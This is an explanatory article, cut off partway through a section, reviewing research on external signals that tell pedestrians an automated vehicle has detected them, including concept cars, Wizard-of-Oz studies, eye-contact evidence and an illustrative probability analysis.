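# Do signals that an automated vehicle has seen a pedestrian change how people cross, and why do people want them?

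## What an awareness signal is and how its effects are measured

Pedestrians often look at a driver's face for a sign that the driver has noticed them. An automated vehicle cannot provide this sign, since the driver's seat may be empty or the person in it may be reading. Since the mid-2010s, car makers and researchers have proposed putting lights, displays, sounds and artificial eyes on the outside of the vehicle instead. These devices are called external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on the subject from 2014 to 2025. Of these, 424 include pedestrians and 89 deal with what the message should be. One possible message is that the vehicle has detected the person at the kerb, and a visible or audible sign with that meaning is called an awareness signal.

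A woman wants to cross a street with no traffic light or zebra crossing. A driverless car is 40 metres away and travelling at 30 km/h, so it will reach her in just under five seconds unless it brakes. A steady turquoise lamp on the roof would be a status signal. It would show her that the car is driving itself, and it would look the same if the street were empty. A spot of light that appears on her side of the windscreen and moves when she moves would be an awareness signal, showing that the sensors have detected her. A slow pulse along the whole front of the car could be an intent signal, meaning that the car is going to stop for her, if she knows the code. The word WALK on a display would be an advisory signal, since it concerns what she should do rather than what the car will do.

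Signals of intent or advice bear directly on whether a pedestrian should step out, but a signal of awareness does not by itself. "I have seen you" is true both of a car that is about to brake for her and of one that has detected her, predicted that she will wait, and kept its speed. She has to infer whether the car will yield from her experience of drivers or from the way the car moves.

*Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin, 2018) distinguishes between communicating awareness and communicating intent, terms that later work has largely kept. Communicating awareness is the vehicle's ability to "acknowledge the pedestrian's presence", and communicating intent is its ability to convey its next action, such as stopping or not stopping. The European research project interACT made nearly the same distinction, and in *Testing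 external HMI designs for automated vehicles*, Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues call the two strategies perception-based and intention-based. However, their perception-based strategy tells people both that the vehicle has detected them and that it will react to them. The second part describes the vehicle's future behaviour, if only vaguely, so a pedestrian who has learned this meaning of the signal has also learned something about the vehicle's intent.

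*Principles for External Human–Machine Interfaces* (2023), a set of 17 recommendations from a German research project, calls for a permanent status signal on any vehicle that drives without needing a person to watch the road. It also calls for intent signals when the vehicle slows, stops, gives way or sets off, and advises against instructions on legal and safety grounds. Tran and colleagues found the same preference for information over advice across earlier reviews, partly because an instruction meant for one pedestrian may not suit any of the others who can see it. None of the 17 principles is specifically about awareness signals. They appear only in a warning about side effects, which gives an example of good practice: a directed signal that shows which road users the vehicle has detected and is addressing.

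### From sensor to lamp

To give an awareness signal, the vehicle's sensors must first detect a person and locate her relative to the car. Software then determines whether to signal to her, because a busy pavement may hold thirty people, most of whom don't want to cross. If so, it switches on a lamp, a display or a loudspeaker. A light that points at someone must also keep adjusting its direction. A pedestrian at the kerb is almost straight ahead of a distant car but well to one side of a near one, so the lit spot has to move outward along the windscreen as the car approaches, even if she stands still.

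Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent filed in December 2013, gives an early account of this chain. It covers a self-driving vehicle that detects a pedestrian about to cross, works out how to respond, and gives notice by a sign, lights, a loudspeaker or a physical signalling device. In the patent's abstract, the vehicle notifies the pedestrian of what it is doing or is about to do. This signals intent, and the pedestrian can only infer that the vehicle has detected them. A later Google patent with the same title, from November 2015, seems to go further. Mahadevan and colleagues summarise it as covering intent cues, awareness cues or both.

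A recent proposal for regulation gives a clearer idea of how good the sensing would have to be. *EU-Project HEIDI* (Leute, Maier and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a three-year European project whose partners included BMW and the parts maker Marelli. Its draft rule has three messages: road user detected, vehicle will slow or stop, and vehicle will keep its speed or accelerate. A vehicle that shows them must reliably detect pedestrians and cyclists at 30 metres, recognise their intention and calculate measures such as the time to collision. The signal may operate only below 55 km/h, a speed at which a car covers those 30 metres in about two seconds. If the system fails, the signal must go dark. That is sensible, but it means that a pedestrian who sees an unlit lamp can't tell whether the car has failed to detect her, has classified her as irrelevant or has faulty equipment.

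### What the signals look like

The Nissan IDS, a 2015 concept car, has a line of LEDs along its side. According to Nissan's *Drive when you like, Enjoy the freedom to relax*, the line signals to people that the car is aware of them, while a display at the front shows text such as "After you". Nissan named the line the "Intention Indicator", but by Mahadevan's definitions it is an awareness signal, and the text at the front is closer to intent or advice. Nissan Insider's *Nissan IDS Concept points to autonomous future* describes the strip as shining red when pedestrians or cyclists are near, while Electric Cars Report (2015), in almost identical text, describes it as shining white. A strip that lights up because somebody is nearby does not show whom the car has detected, so two people on the same kerb would see the same line even if the car had detected only one of them.

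Mercedes-Benz tried to address this in its "cooperative car", an experimental S-Class saloon. *Daimler reveals S-Class that 'talks' to pedestrians* (Billington, 2018) reports that light stripes on the roof imitated eye contact to show that the car had recognised a pedestrian. According to *Daimler lets autonomous vehicles communicate with pedestrians* (Hammerschmidt, 2019), steady turquoise light meant automated driving, slow flashing meant braking and fast flashing meant setting off. Small rows of point lights showed that the car had noticed someone, and flashed only at people whose path was relevant to the car's. New Atlas adds that some of the roof lights were visible only to people directly in the car's path. The roof therefore signalled status, intent and awareness, and pedestrians had to tell these apart by rhythm and position. An earlier Mercedes concept, the Vision Urbanetic van,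 showed more literally that it had detected people, by reproducing their outlines on its bodywork.

The interACT project built the two designs that appear most often in the experiments. *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), an outdoor study at the Technical University of Munich, describes both as fitted to a BMW i3s. One is a cyan light band that runs beneath the windscreen, alongside the bonnet and along the edge of the roof. The whole band can glow or pulse, or just a narrow section can light up. To signal awareness, the section nearest to the pedestrian lights up and follows her as she walks. Anyone can see the band, and the position of the lit section shows whom the signal is meant for. A bystander can misread that position and think the signal is for him, which *Principles for External Human–Machine Interfaces* specifically warns could cause accidents. The other design is a lamp at the top of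 the windscreen with an adjustable aperture. When the aperture is partly closed, only a person at a certain angle can see the light. This avoids addressing bystanders by mistake, but the pedestrian sees only a point of light and has to know what it means.

Eyes and speech are familiar from human contact, so pedestrians have less to learn. In one prototype by Mahadevan and colleagues, a screen on the front of the vehicle showed an animated face whose eyes began centred, moved from side to side as if searching, and then turned towards the participant. In two others, a recorded voice said "I can see you", either from a loudspeaker on the vehicle or from a phone in the participant's hand. The loudspeaker message could be meant for anyone within earshot. The awareness signal in the remaining prototype, a blinking blue strip, also doesn't show which person the vehicle has seen, and pedestrians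 need to be told what it means.

Lights and displays have been studied most. Tran and colleagues counted 163 publications on light-based designs and 153 on displays, compared with 47 on eyes, faces and other human-like features and 44 on sound. Only 13 examined whether an interface can address a specific road user, even though the meaning of "I have seen you" depends on that ability.

### Cars that only appear to drive themselves

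Most of the outdoor evidence comes from hidden-driver studies, also called Wizard of Oz studies, in which a person secretly controls a vehicle that is presented as automated. In *Go Ahead, Please!*, the driver and a co-driver sat beneath seat covers so that the BMW looked empty. The 30 participants thought they were helping to test GPS tracking. They walked a set course while an experimenter used a walkie-talkie to time their encounters with the car, which approached at 20 km/h and stopped every time. The co-driver used a tablet to switch on the signal at a fixed point, as braking began. Mahadevan and colleagues used a looser version of this method. They steered a Segway along a corridor by remote control. In a car park, they drove a car with two researchers in plain view, after telling participants that the two were aboard only to collect data.

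The method lets researchers test how pedestrians respond to a real vehicle before the technology is ready. Because a person decides when the lamp comes on, the experiment does not test detection. Participants see an awareness signal that is always right, and in Munich the car also always yielded. The results therefore show how people respond to a perfect signal, but give little evidence of how they would respond to one that misses people or lights up for a pedestrian the car will not stop for.

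Experiments also differ in what participants know beforehand. Mahadevan's group gave them a sheet that explained each interface and let them consult it during the trials. The Munich group explained nothing until participants had finished walking. The same awareness signal could do well with an explanation and badly without one.

### What counts as an effect

The commonest behavioural measure is crossing initiation time:

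crossing initiation time = time of the first step − time at which the vehicle passes a reference point

*Go Ahead, Please!* measured crossing initiation time as the time between the car's right front wheel touching a virtual line, drawn on the video footage 7 metres from the participant, and the participant's leading leg visibly bending for the step into the road. Both the signal and the braking began at the line, so this time reflects a response to both. Only a comparison with runs that had braking but no signal can separate their effects.

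Other researchers use the same name for a different measure. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment, recorded when participants pressed a button to show that they felt safe to cross, and nobody took a step. Tran and colleagues abandoned the idea of pooling results in a meta-analysis partly because measures with the same label had different definitions. A saving of half a second is meaningful within one experiment, but raw times from different experiments are usually not comparable.

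Average crossing times can mislead even within one experiment. Schieben and colleagues report a study at Leeds in which 14 people in virtual-reality headsets crossed in front of cars that had no external signal. Of all the crossings, 51% began before the car slowed, 31% only after it had stopped, and 18% in between. The mean start time can therefore fall at a moment when hardly anyone steps out. A signal that persuaded a few late crossers to go early would lower the mean noticeably without changing anyone else's behaviour. With practice over repeated blocks of trials, participants also crossed more often while the car was braking and less often after it had stopped.

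An earlier step is more efficient, because the pedestrian waits less and the car can move off sooner. Whether it is safer depends on whether the car stops. Suppose a signal brings the woman's first step forward by one second. If the car stops as planned, she saves a second. If it does not, she loses a second in which she might have noticed that it was not braking, and at 20 km/h the car covers about 5.6 metres in that time. By the test used in the Leeds work, a better signal should therefore produce both an earlier start and a larger safety margin, which is the time between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car arriving. Some newer studies report efficiency and safety separately. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, measured crossing efficiency, gaze distraction and interaction safety, and found that a signal adapted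 to the pedestrian's recognised intention improved the first two while safety held steady. Leute and colleagues tracked car and pedestrian together with 38 infrared cameras, so they could calculate distances, times to collision and how long each encounter took to resolve.

A more direct approach is to count wrong decisions, keeping the two kinds of error separate because one is far more dangerous. Mahadevan and colleagues recorded separately the participants who stayed put when they could have crossed, which loses a few seconds, and those who chose to cross when they should have waited, who on a real street may be hit. A signal that simply made everyone bolder would reduce the first error and increase the second, so a single total of incorrect decisions can hide an increase in dangerous ones. Counting the dangerous errors also requires trials in which the vehicle does not stop. Mahadevan's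 group included such trials, but for safety reasons participants in the car study only signalled their choice and never stepped in front of the vehicle, which made the task less realistic. In the Munich study the car stopped on every run, so the study could not detect anyone crossing when they should have waited.

Head turns and gaze show where a pedestrian's attention goes. Researchers can count head turns from video, but they need an eye tracker to establish what a person looks at. It is not obvious whether more or less looking is better. A pedestrian has to look at an awareness signal for it to work, but a second look may mean doubt, and interpreting one car's lights leaves less time to watch the rest of the traffic. Sun's group counted less gaze distraction as an improvement, which is reasonable for a signal meant to help pedestrians decide quickly.

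The remaining measures are self-reports. Perceived safety is how safe a person says she feels, comfort is how free from strain she found the encounter, and trust is how ready she is to rely on the vehicle. Questionnaires blur these distinctions. The "perceived safety" item in *Go Ahead, Please!* asked participants to agree or disagree with the statement "I felt very confident interacting with" each signal, which could equally measure trust. Participants answered it after all the runs and only for the three signals, not for the car without one, so high scores cannot show that a signal made anyone feel safer than no signal would have. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* asked about safety and trust separately, after every trial, with and without the signal. None of these ratings measures risk, because a person can feel safe in front of a car that is not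 going to stop.

### Three comparisons

An experiment can credit an effect to awareness only if its conditions differ in awareness. Three pairings of conditions answer three different questions.

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Awareness signal against no signal | Whether the signal changes anything, including through what people infer from it about stopping |
| Awareness signal against intent signal | Which of the two messages works better alone |
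| Awareness and intent together against intent alone | What awareness adds once the pedestrian knows what the car will do |

Some invented figures show why the bottom row matters. Suppose people take 2.5 seconds to step out with no signal, 2.0 with an awareness signal, 1.5 with an intent signal and 1.5 with both. The awareness signal makes people step out half a second sooner than no signal, but adding it to an intent signal makes no difference. The most likely explanation is that people used "it has seen me" as a rough stand-in for "it will stop", and no longer needed it once the car signalled that it would stop. Awareness would have a value of its own if the combination instead reduced the time to 1.2 seconds, or left the time unchanged but raised perceived safety.

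Many experiments make none of these comparisons. All four prototypes by Mahadevan and colleagues combined an awareness signal with an intent signal, and the baseline was a vehicle with neither, so any advantage over the baseline can only be attributed to the combination. The 2026 virtual-reality study has the same problem, though less obviously. Its strip of light has a bright section that moves towards the pedestrian, like an awareness signal, but only when the car is yielding, so participants who learned the rule could infer intent from it. To isolate the effect of pointing at the pedestrian, one would have to compare this strip with one that brightens when the car is yielding but stays still.

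*Go Ahead, Please!* is rare in including all three comparisons. Participants met the car with no signal, with the lit section that followed them (awareness), with the slow pulse that meant it was giving way (intent), and with the pulse and the directed lamp together. The moving section showed awareness when it was signalled alone, but the lamp showed it when it was combined with intent, because the researchers saw no point in pairing two devices with the same message. If the lamp adds nothing to the pulse, the reason may be that pedestrians gain nothing from an awareness signal once they know the car's intent, or only that the lamp was small. Participants could also see the car brake in every condition, so even without a signal they had some evidence of what it would do.

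## What pedestrians learn from a driver's attention, and what a signal could replace

Road authorities in California, Arizona and Alberta advise pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers before crossing. This could help because a driver may be more willing to stop for someone who is looking at him, and because the pedestrian may find out whether he has seen her. An awareness signal on a driverless car could show her that the car has detected her, but looking at the car will not affect its behavior unless its developers have programmed it to respond to her gaze.

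### What a stare does to drivers

The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes a field experiment that Nicolas Guéguen, Sébastien Meineri and Chloé Eyssartier published in 2015. Two male and two female students waited at four pedestrian crossings. A student looked at the driver's face until the car stopped or passed for ten drivers in a row, then looked just above the driver's head for the next ten. *Conditions that influence drivers' yielding behaviour*, by Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues, reports that among the 2,560 drivers, 67.7% of those the student stared at stopped, compared with 55.1% of the others. The students knew which condition they were in, so they may also have stood or moved differently.

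In 2017 the researchers Nick Brown and James Heathers reported implausible statistics, response rates and fieldwork in ten other studies by Guéguen from before 2015, according to Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author earns five expressions of concern* (2023). His university investigated and cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from "Bust Size and Hitchhiking" author retracted* (2025) reports that a journal then withdrew five more papers, one of them on eye contact between women and men, citing implausible methods and a lack of ethics approval. The crossing experiment is not among these papers, but its result needs support from other researchers.

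That support is mixed. On a Beijing road with a 40 km/h limit, Ren and colleagues (2016) found that drivers braked earlier and approached more slowly when a pedestrian stared at them. But in 960 observations, Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi (1975) found that drivers slowed or stopped more for a pedestrian who did not look at the car. Bourquin's group tested how turning drivers responded to a man with a white cane at traffic lights, with 20 trials per condition. The experimenter judged that 60% of drivers yielded when the man looked straight ahead and 40% when he kept his face turned towards the car. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few trials the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the French study.

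The 1975 result may have arisen because, in the condition without eye contact, the pedestrian pretended to be busy with a wallet or a paper, which gave drivers reason to think he had not noticed them. A driver who sees a pedestrian watching the car can leave it to her to wait. However, in *The identification of factors affecting drivers' perceived risk in pedestrian-vehicle interaction*, Kooijman found that people watching traffic videos from the driver's position perceived more risk when the pedestrian made eye contact, which suggests that eye contact makes drivers more alert. Both reactions are plausible, and which is stronger may depend on who is expected to give way.

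### What pedestrians can see of the driver

A pedestrian can learn from a driver's attention only if the driver shows it and the pedestrian can see it. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) covers 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver. Pedestrians had priority at only one site, a zebra crossing in Munich. No driver sounded the horn, and two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, while 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

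The team questioned 144 pedestrians right after they crossed, and 27% said the driver had returned their eye contact. In Leeds and Athens, about half said they had used no information from the driver, and pedestrians mentioned the vehicle's speed and distance far more often than information from the driver.

These figures are good evidence that horns, flashing lights and gestures are rare on urban roads with a 50 km/h limit, but weaker evidence about eye contact. The team removed "clearly made eye contact" from the observers' checklist after a pilot because nobody could be certain of it from the roadside. Some of the 89% who looked towards the vehicle may have been looking at the driver, and others at the wheels. The only figure for eye contact therefore comes from pedestrians' own accounts, which may be wrong.

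*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to distrust such accounts. The researchers, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether people could see a driver's eyes at all. They photographed a Lincoln saloon from 5 to 30 metres away in nine lighting conditions, including glare, tree shadow and night. Online, 180 people judged whether anyone was in the driver's seat, and another 180 judged whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera. Both groups could also answer that they couldn't see.

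Participants answered "I can't see" 71% of the time when asked about the driver's presence and 87% of the time when asked about his gaze. For gaze, the share was 91% at 15 metres and still 60% at 5 metres. When participants did judge his gaze, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two options. Before the test, 66% said they try to make eye contact with drivers, and 79% believed pedestrians can do so through a windscreen. Afterwards, only 53% still believed this was possible.

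At 20 mph, a car 30 metres away arrives in about 3.3 seconds, which AlAdawy and colleagues say is too short a gap for most pedestrians to accept. Most people who cross ahead of the car must therefore have decided while it was further away, when hardly anyone could have seen the driver. They suggest that people decide from the car's movement and explain the decision afterwards. For example, a pedestrian who looks at the windscreen and then sees the car slow may conclude that the driver met her eye.

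The timing argument holds for a car that keeps its speed, but a pedestrian who waits to see whether the car will stop may decide when it is 10 metres away and barely moving. A still photograph also leaves out head turns, which are easier to notice than gaze direction. Based on the study, eye contact is therefore very unlikely to guide people who cross well ahead of a moving car, but it could still matter in the last few metres.

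### When a driver's look makes a difference

Pedestrians look at drivers more at low speeds. De Winter and Dodou's (2022) review of arguments for and against such signals, *External human–machine interfaces*, describes a study by Uttley and colleagues in a car park, where pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. Drivers they looked at tended either to stop or to carry on, while the others more often slowed down without stopping, possibly because they were hesitating. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* summarises a more recent American study in which drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters. That is much more communication than in the three European cities, but the American figure includes movement and gaze as well as waving. The two results are compatible if people communicate mainly through how they move and where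 they look.

Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, tested when a driver's eye contact affects how safe pedestrians feel. In an online experiment, 1,835 people from 64 countries watched 13 animated videos twice each and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. A small car approached at 13 km/h. In 11 of the videos, it began to brake about 20 metres away, stopped for five seconds and drove off. The driver turned his head towards the viewer and away again at different moments.

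When the car stopped, 31% of viewers were holding the key to indicate that they felt safe if the driver had not yet looked at them, compared with 50% if he had turned towards them as the car began to brake. A look that began with the braking also had more effect at that point than one that had lasted from the start of the video. If the driver looked away when the car stopped, fewer people felt safe than if he had never looked. His eye contact made little difference when the car did not brake or once it had started to drive off.

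The pattern suggests that pedestrians use a driver's look to interpret the car's movement. A car can slow for many reasons, such as a parking space, a junction or somebody else on the pavement. If the driver turns to a pedestrian just as he brakes, he is probably braking for her. If he looks at her without slowing, she learns only that he has seen her and is coming anyway.

The experiment probably overstates how large the effect would be on a street. The videos gave a narrow, zoomed-in view of the car, with the driver visible through the windscreen. Participants were told that some drivers would make eye contact, and after each video they had to say whether this one had. Onkhar and colleagues mention an earlier pair of experiments, using images from a cyclist's position, in which directing participants' attention to such details seems to have mattered. Eye contact made people more willing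 to cross in the experiment where they also rated features of the vehicle, but not in the one where they had to decide quickly whether to stop or go. They also cite an experiment by Faas and colleagues with 65 pedestrians, who felt safer in front of a driver who looked at them than in front of one reading a newspaper, but did not start to cross any earlier. A driver's look clearly can make people feel safer, but there is weaker evidence that it changes when they step out.

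### Does an empty driver's seat leave a gap?

In their review, De Winter and Dodou set out the usual case for external interfaces. The argument is that traffic is partly social, and drivers' eye contact and gestures keep encounters with pedestrians safe. Automation removes these cues, leaving a "social interaction void" that a device on the outside of the vehicle has to fill. They also present objections to this argument and replies to those objections, without reaching a verdict.

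The claim that eye contact keeps encounters safe is too strong, given the findings from Leeds, Athens, Munich and MIT. De Winter and Dodou reply that a cue can matter without being essential. They point to moments when a car is slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it will stop. These moments may be uncommon, but they are when a pedestrian most needs help. The reply is convincing, but it supports only the narrower claim that a driverless car takes away an aid for unclear cases at close range.

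De Winter and Dodou conclude that the driver's absence is "not disastrous" but may cause some uncertainty. They cite work by Moore and colleagues, who found that people usually crossed without noticing anything special about an apparently automated car, and hardly changed their walking even when the driver's seat was empty. In a study that Lee and Domeyer summarise, only 30% of cyclists mentioned unprompted that a car had no driver, although 98% said when asked that they had noticed. An occupied driver's seat could be worse than an empty one, because a pedestrian who makes eye contact with a passenger sitting there may think the driver has seen her, even though that person is not driving. A status signal could correct that mistake, but an awareness signal might not.

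The case also assumes that movement alone is an inadequate guide. De Winter and Dodou support this with crash data from Habibovic and Davidsson, who analysed 56 collisions at European intersections involving 20 pedestrians and 36 cyclists. In 36 of the 56 collisions, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by wrongly believing that the driver had seen them. This is the strongest evidence that a false belief about awareness can be dangerous. However, crash data leave out the far more numerous encounters in which people judged correctly, so they do not show how unreliable movement is. An awareness signal would have prevented a crash caused by such a false belief only if the victim had noticed that the signal was not lit. De Winter and Dodou themselves mention another remedy, a vehicle that reliably detects people and slows for them, which would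 make the false belief harmless.

Finally, even if pedestrians do lose useful information when there is no driver to watch, a signal might not be able to replace it. A review that de Winter and Dodou cite had counted 70 designs by mid-2019, and researchers disagreed about colours, text and how to address one person in a group. Pedestrians may also find the signals distracting, or rely on them when the signals are wrong. In reply, de Winter and Dodou argue that signals need not imitate a driver. An automated vehicle could announce its plan before it starts to brake, which they call "superhuman performance".

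This reply justifies signals by the new information they offer, so it no longer matters whether pedestrians used to look at drivers. It also favours intent signals, since the advantage is in announcing a stop early. Awareness signals could also offer something new, because a car's sensors may detect a pedestrian when she is too far away to see a driver's eyes. But Onkhar's evidence suggests that, at that point, knowing that the driver has seen her does little to make her feel safe.

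After a decade of such research, Lee and Domeyer judge that the need for external interfaces "remains unclear". The International Organization for Standardization also takes no position on the need in its guidance, the latest of which is from 2025. It recommends that any signals agree with the vehicle's motion, give no advice and convey at most three messages, so an awareness signal would have to be one of those three.

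### What the message is worth as information

A simple calculation shows when it might. Suppose a pedestrian is watching a car that has not yet begun to slow down. Let *d* be the chance that the car has detected her, and *s* the chance that it yields if it has. Assume that it never yields to someone it has not detected. Without a signal,

chance that the car yields = *d* × *s*

Suppose a car yields to a pedestrian only if it has detected her. It detects her with probability *d* and, once it has, yields with probability *s*, so the chance that it yields is *s* × *d*. If a perfectly reliable lamp lights up, she knows that the car has detected her, and the chance rises to *s*. The gain is *s* × (1 − *d*), so the lamp is most informative when detection is doubtful and yielding after detection is nearly certain.

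The following numbers are invented for illustration. At a zebra crossing on a dark evening, *d* might be 0.6 and *s* 0.95. The chance of yielding is then 0.57 without a lamp and 0.95 with the lamp lit. In daylight, halfway along a street where cars have priority, *d* might be 0.95 and *s* only 0.6. The chance without a lamp is again 0.57, but the lit lamp raises it only to 0.60, because she was already fairly sure that the car had detected her and mainly doubted that it would yield.

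Now suppose the lamp also lights up for 10% of the people the car has not detected, perhaps because it was meant for someone beside them. In the zebra crossing example, out of 100 pedestrians, the lamp lights correctly for 60 and falsely for 4 of the other 40. The chance that the car has detected a person who sees the lamp lit is 60/64, or about 0.94. Multiplied by 0.95, this gives a 0.89 chance of yielding. The signal is still useful, but it misleads 4 of the 64 people who see it lit.

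Pedestrians can also learn from a lamp that stays dark. Suppose the lamp lights for 90% of the people the car has detected and never lights for anyone else. If the car has detected 60 of 100 pedestrians, the lamp stays dark for 6 of them and for the 40 it has not detected. A pedestrian who sees a dark lamp therefore has a 6/46, or about 0.13, chance of having been detected, compared with 0.6 before she looked. The chance that the car will yield to her is only about 0.12.

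| Chance that the car yields (illustrative) | *d* = 0.6, *s* = 0.95 | *d* = 0.95, *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Car without a lamp | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Perfect lamp, lit | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Lamp with 10% false signals, lit | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Lamp that misses 10% of detected people, dark | 0.12 | 0.39 |

In the daylight example, an unlit lamp changes her estimate much more than a lit one. But an unlit lamp is easy to overlook, and it warns her only if she knows the car has one. If half of all driverless cars have lamps and she can't tell which, the chance in the evening example that a car with no lit lamp has detected her is about 0.45, because many such cars have no lamp. While only some cars carry the signal, pedestrians will learn little from its absence.

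Her decision depends on her own estimates of these values. A manufacturer may know that its car detects 999 pedestrians in 1,000, but a person who has never encountered such a car may think it has at most an even chance of detecting her. She can learn a lot from a lit lamp at first, but less as she comes to trust the sensors.

Information is also useful only if it could change what she does. If being hit is 1,000 times as bad for her as having to wait, she should step out only when the chance that the car will yield is above 0.999. Both 0.57 and 0.95 are well below that, so she should wait for the car to slow down whether or not the lamp is lit. Even a perfect awareness signal cannot raise the chance above *s*. The signal might still prompt her to get ready, or to keep watching this car rather than look for a gap behind it.

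Once the car begins to brake, most of her uncertainty disappears, but she still doesn't know whether it is braking for her or will speed up again in a moment. An awareness signal can help with this, as the driver's turning head did in Onkhar's videos. The calculation also assumed that a car never stops for someone it hasn't detected, whereas real cars stop for red lights, queues and other pedestrians. The more often they stop for such reasons, the less she gains from knowing that the car has detected her.

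### Being acknowledged

People may value "I have seen you" for reasons that the calculation leaves out. When two people make eye contact, each sees that the other has noticed them. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) draws on a classic account by the psychologists Argyle and Dean, in which eye contact can, among other things, show that someone is open to communication and establish or recognise a social relationship. AlAdawy and colleagues similarly distinguish looking to see from looking to communicate. A pedestrian who can't make out the driver may still face the windscreen so that the driver sees her looking.

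Pedestrians describe exchanges that go beyond checking whether a driver has seen them. A report by the Washington Traffic Safety Commission mentions people who make eye contact and then look purposefully across the street to show where they mean to go, and people who mouth "thank you". People who thank a driver no longer need to find out whether the driver will stop, and are acknowledging that the driver did something for them. Guéguen and his co-authors also proposed social explanations for their result: a stare might work as a wordless order to stop or create a brief friendly relationship between strangers.

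The informational value of an awareness signal is how much it improves a pedestrian's judgement of what the car will do. Its social value is what she gets from being acknowledged, such as a feeling that the car is treating her as a person rather than an obstacle. The signal replaces only part of a shared look, because it can show her that the car has detected her but not whether the car has detected that she saw the signal. When a driver and a pedestrian each know that the other has seen them, the driver can hand responsibility to the pedestrian, as the drivers in the 1975 experiment may have done when the pedestrian was watching them.

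Two experiments that de Winter and Dodou describe come close to separating the two values. Epke and colleagues had pedestrians gesture towards a simulated automated car, which displayed "I SEE YOU" in reply. Pedestrians who received the reply could stop gesturing sooner because they knew the gesture had got through, which is the useful information that Argyle and Dean's open channel provides. In an experiment by Colley and colleagues, the car displayed "Thank you" to a pedestrian who had waved it through, or "You're welcome" to one who had thanked it for stopping. These messages raised trust and perceived safety, even though the car and the pedestrian had already settled who would go first. Courtesy may explain this, but a car that recognises a wave may also seem competent, in which case the pedestrian has learned something about its sensors.

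If people want awareness signals only for information, the signals should lose their appeal once the car has visibly stopped or signalled that it will, but people who also want acknowledgement should still prefer them. A signal's social value also depends less on its accuracy. A lamp that displayed a greeting to everyone near a crossing, whether or not the sensors had detected them, might make people feel noticed without showing whether the car had detected them.

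## Experiments in simulators, virtual reality and video

An awareness signal is most likely to do harm when the car has detected a pedestrian but is not going to stop. Researchers cannot let volunteers step out in front of such a car, so they film it or simulate it. In video studies, participants watch a car approach on a screen and press a key when they would cross. In virtual reality, participants see the street around them through a headset, and in some laboratories they can walk a few metres across it. The car approaches at the same speed and brakes at the same point each time, so if people decide earlier when the signal is lit, the car's movement cannot be the reason.

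### Eyes that turn towards the pedestrian

Artificial eyes are the most literal substitute for a driver's look. Chang, Toda and colleagues (2017), in *Eyes on a car*, added them to a car in a virtual street. People made the correct crossing decision more quickly than with an ordinary car, and they felt safer about crossing when the eyes looked at them. Chang's group intended the gaze to mean that the car was going to stop, so the study tested a signal of intent, even though the eyes resembled an awareness signal.

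Five years later, the group tested whether eyes keep people from walking in front of a car that isn't stopping, which quick decisions do not show. The University of Tokyo's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022) describes the experiment. The researchers fitted a golf cart with two large remote-controlled eyes, covered its windscreen to hide the driver, and filmed it with 360-degree cameras from a pedestrian's position. Nine women and nine men, aged 18 to 49, watched the films in a headset. They played someone in a hurry to cross a campus road away from any crossing. Each person had three seconds to decide whether to cross, and did this 40 times. The cart had eyes or no eyes, and was either going to stop or going to drive on. The eyes looked at the pedestrian if the cart was going to stop and away if it was not.

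The men often chose to cross when the cart was not stopping, and the eyes reduced these dangerous errors. The women more often waited when they could have crossed, and the eyes reduced those errors instead. The researchers had not expected a difference between the sexes, and with nine people in each group it may not recur. Men and women could also have read the eyes the same way, since each group improved where it had been making the most mistakes, as it would with any informative signal.

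When the cart had no eyes, participants did not know whether it had noticed them, according to the university. The experiment therefore compared a perfectly reliable signal with something close to guesswork, whereas on a street a pedestrian can usually wait and see whether the car slows.

A more serious gap is that the Tokyo films never showed the cart looking at a pedestrian and then driving on, as a real automated car often would. The cart was going to stop whenever it had seen the pedestrian, and only then, so anyone who noticed this could use the eyes as a stop signal. The results show that people can do this within three seconds, but not what they would do if they learned only that the cart had seen them.

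A full face could separate acknowledgement from yielding, since a person can look straight at someone and still refuse to give way. One concept displays a virtual human character whose gaze shows whether the car acknowledges the pedestrian and whose facial expression shows whether the car is yielding, not yielding or cruising. Because gaze and expression can vary independently, an experimenter can keep the expression at "not yielding" and change only where the character looks. If more people stepped out when the character looked at them than when it looked elsewhere, acknowledgement alone would be making them bolder.

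Eyes have one advantage over an unlit lamp, because a pedestrian can see when they point elsewhere. Many of the men in Tokyo said the situation felt more dangerous when the eyes looked away. But a pair of eyes can face only one person. If the car has detected four people at the kerb, three of them will see its eyes pointing at somebody else.

### Signals that nobody has explained

Most people will see their first awareness signal without instructions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Laboratory-based Tests Suggest the Use of External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022) summarises a study of how people interpret such signals, which the country's road safety agency published in 2021. Thirty people watched videos of a black Cadillac on which the researchers had superimposed one of six interfaces. These were a beacon for automated driving, a light bar, a pair of "I see you" eyes, the word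 "Yielding", WALK and DON'T WALK symbols, and flashing headlamps. Each of the 29 trials combined an interface with a manoeuvre, such as yielding before a crosswalk or driving through it.

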